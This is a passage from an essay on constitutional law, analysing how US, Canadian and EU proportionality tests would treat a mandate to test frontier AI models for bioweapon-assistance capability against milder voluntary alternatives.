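- **A voluntary framework.** The EU published a code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the act. A developer could propose keeping the code and dropping the duty. The Commission could reply that Meta refused to sign it.
- **Liability.** EU countries must apply a revised product liability law, which covers software, from December 9, 2026. It does not solve the problem of a company that could never pay for a catastrophe.
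- **Disclosure.** The developer could offer to publish its risks instead of testing for them, but it cannot disclose a danger it has not looked for, and *Fedesa* gave little weight to consumer information.

Canada has no frontier mandate for a developer to challenge. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament suspended. Over the following year, the government appointed its first AI minister, set up a task force on a new AI strategy and proposed making sexual deepfakes a crime, but none of these steps required developers to test frontier models. A developer challenging any future mandate would certainly propose Canada's 2023 voluntary code for advanced generative AI as a milder alternative.

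A developer in Canada would have to rely mainly on freedom of expression, because the Canadian Charter does not protect property or business freedom. Canadian courts define expression broadly to include almost any nonviolent activity meant to convey meaning, and the tobacco ruling recognized a right not to speak. Canadian courts would therefore probably spend less time than US courts on whether the right applies and more on whether the government can justify limiting it.

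### One evaluation duty under each test

The example is again the duty to test every new frontier model for the ability to help build a biological weapon. A developer proposes a free, voluntary government testing service instead. Of 100 hypothetical models with this ability, the duty would expose 80. The table shows how the duty would probably fare if the voluntary service would expose 50, 75 or 85.

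| Test | Service exposes 50 | Service exposes 75 | Service exposes 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US strict scrutiny | Duty survives | Duty survives | Duty fails |
| US intermediate scrutiny | Duty survives | Duty survives | Duty probably survives |
| Canada | Duty survives | Uncertain | Duty probably fails |
| EU | Duty survives | Duty probably survives | Duty probably survives |

In the middle column, the Canadian test could, surprisingly, be harder on the government than strict scrutiny. A Canadian judge could decide that a service exposing 75 dangerous models substantially achieves the goal, or could follow the licence case and decide that missing five more compromises that goal. In the last column, an EU court would probably leave the choice to the legislature, because testing burdens expression only lightly and the gap is small.

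Nobody knows the real figures, so the rules on proof may matter more than the wording of each test. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the government loses under strict scrutiny. It also loses in Canada, unless it can add a convincing common-sense argument, such as that a voluntary service cannot find a danger in a model if the developer never uses the service. Under *Fedesa*, the challenger has to show that the legislature was plainly wrong, so the law stands if the evidence is evenly balanced.

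### Where the balancing happens

A government can make it almost impossible to find a milder alternative by setting an extreme goal. If it wants to eliminate any chance that a model will help build a weapon, only a ban on releasing capable models will do, because filters sometimes miss a request. In the licence case, Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote that courts should admit at the third step that no milder rule would achieve the government's goal, rather than quietly weakening that goal, and then decide at the fourth step whether the law's benefits justify its harm. She relied on Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, who observed that courts take the law's goal as given at the earlier steps.

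The fourth step changes what each side has to prove. Suppose that filters would stop 90 of 100 attempts at misuse and a ban would stop all of them. The ban passes the third step because filters would stop fewer attempts. At the fourth step, the government has to show that stopping the last 10 attempts is worth depriving everyone else of the model. For the testing duty, it would have to show that identifying five more of the dangerous models than the voluntary service would is worth the burden of compulsory tests. The government could make that case much more easily, because the public would lose little or nothing. Justice Breyer wanted the US Supreme Court to weigh the filter cases in much the same way.

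The fourth step decided part of *R. v. K.R.J.* (2016), although the constitutional scholar Peter Hogg had thought the step redundant because he could not find a case that it had decided. In *K.R.J.*, the Supreme Court of Canada would not let judges apply new restrictions on contact with children to people who had committed sexual offenses before the restrictions became law. The government had offered little evidence of how much extra protection the restrictions would provide. An AI regulator would likewise need evidence of how much protection its mandate adds.

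Balancing has a weakness when a law is meant to prevent a possible catastrophe. In the 2007 tobacco case, the law passed the fourth step partly because its goal was "a matter of life or death for millions of people" (judgment on LexisNexis). A government could say the same about almost any AI duty, so judges should ask how much the duty reduces the chance of a disaster, as well as how terrible the disaster would be.

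EU courts also have a final balancing step, but they have given commercial losses little weight. *Fedesa* held in one sentence that the ban's goals justified even substantial losses for some traders. When Pfizer asked to have the antibiotic ban temporarily suspended, the Court of First Instance's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999) announced that economic interests could not outweigh public health. A developer contesting an order to withdraw its model should therefore emphasize what users would lose, since the EU Charter also protects users' right to receive information.
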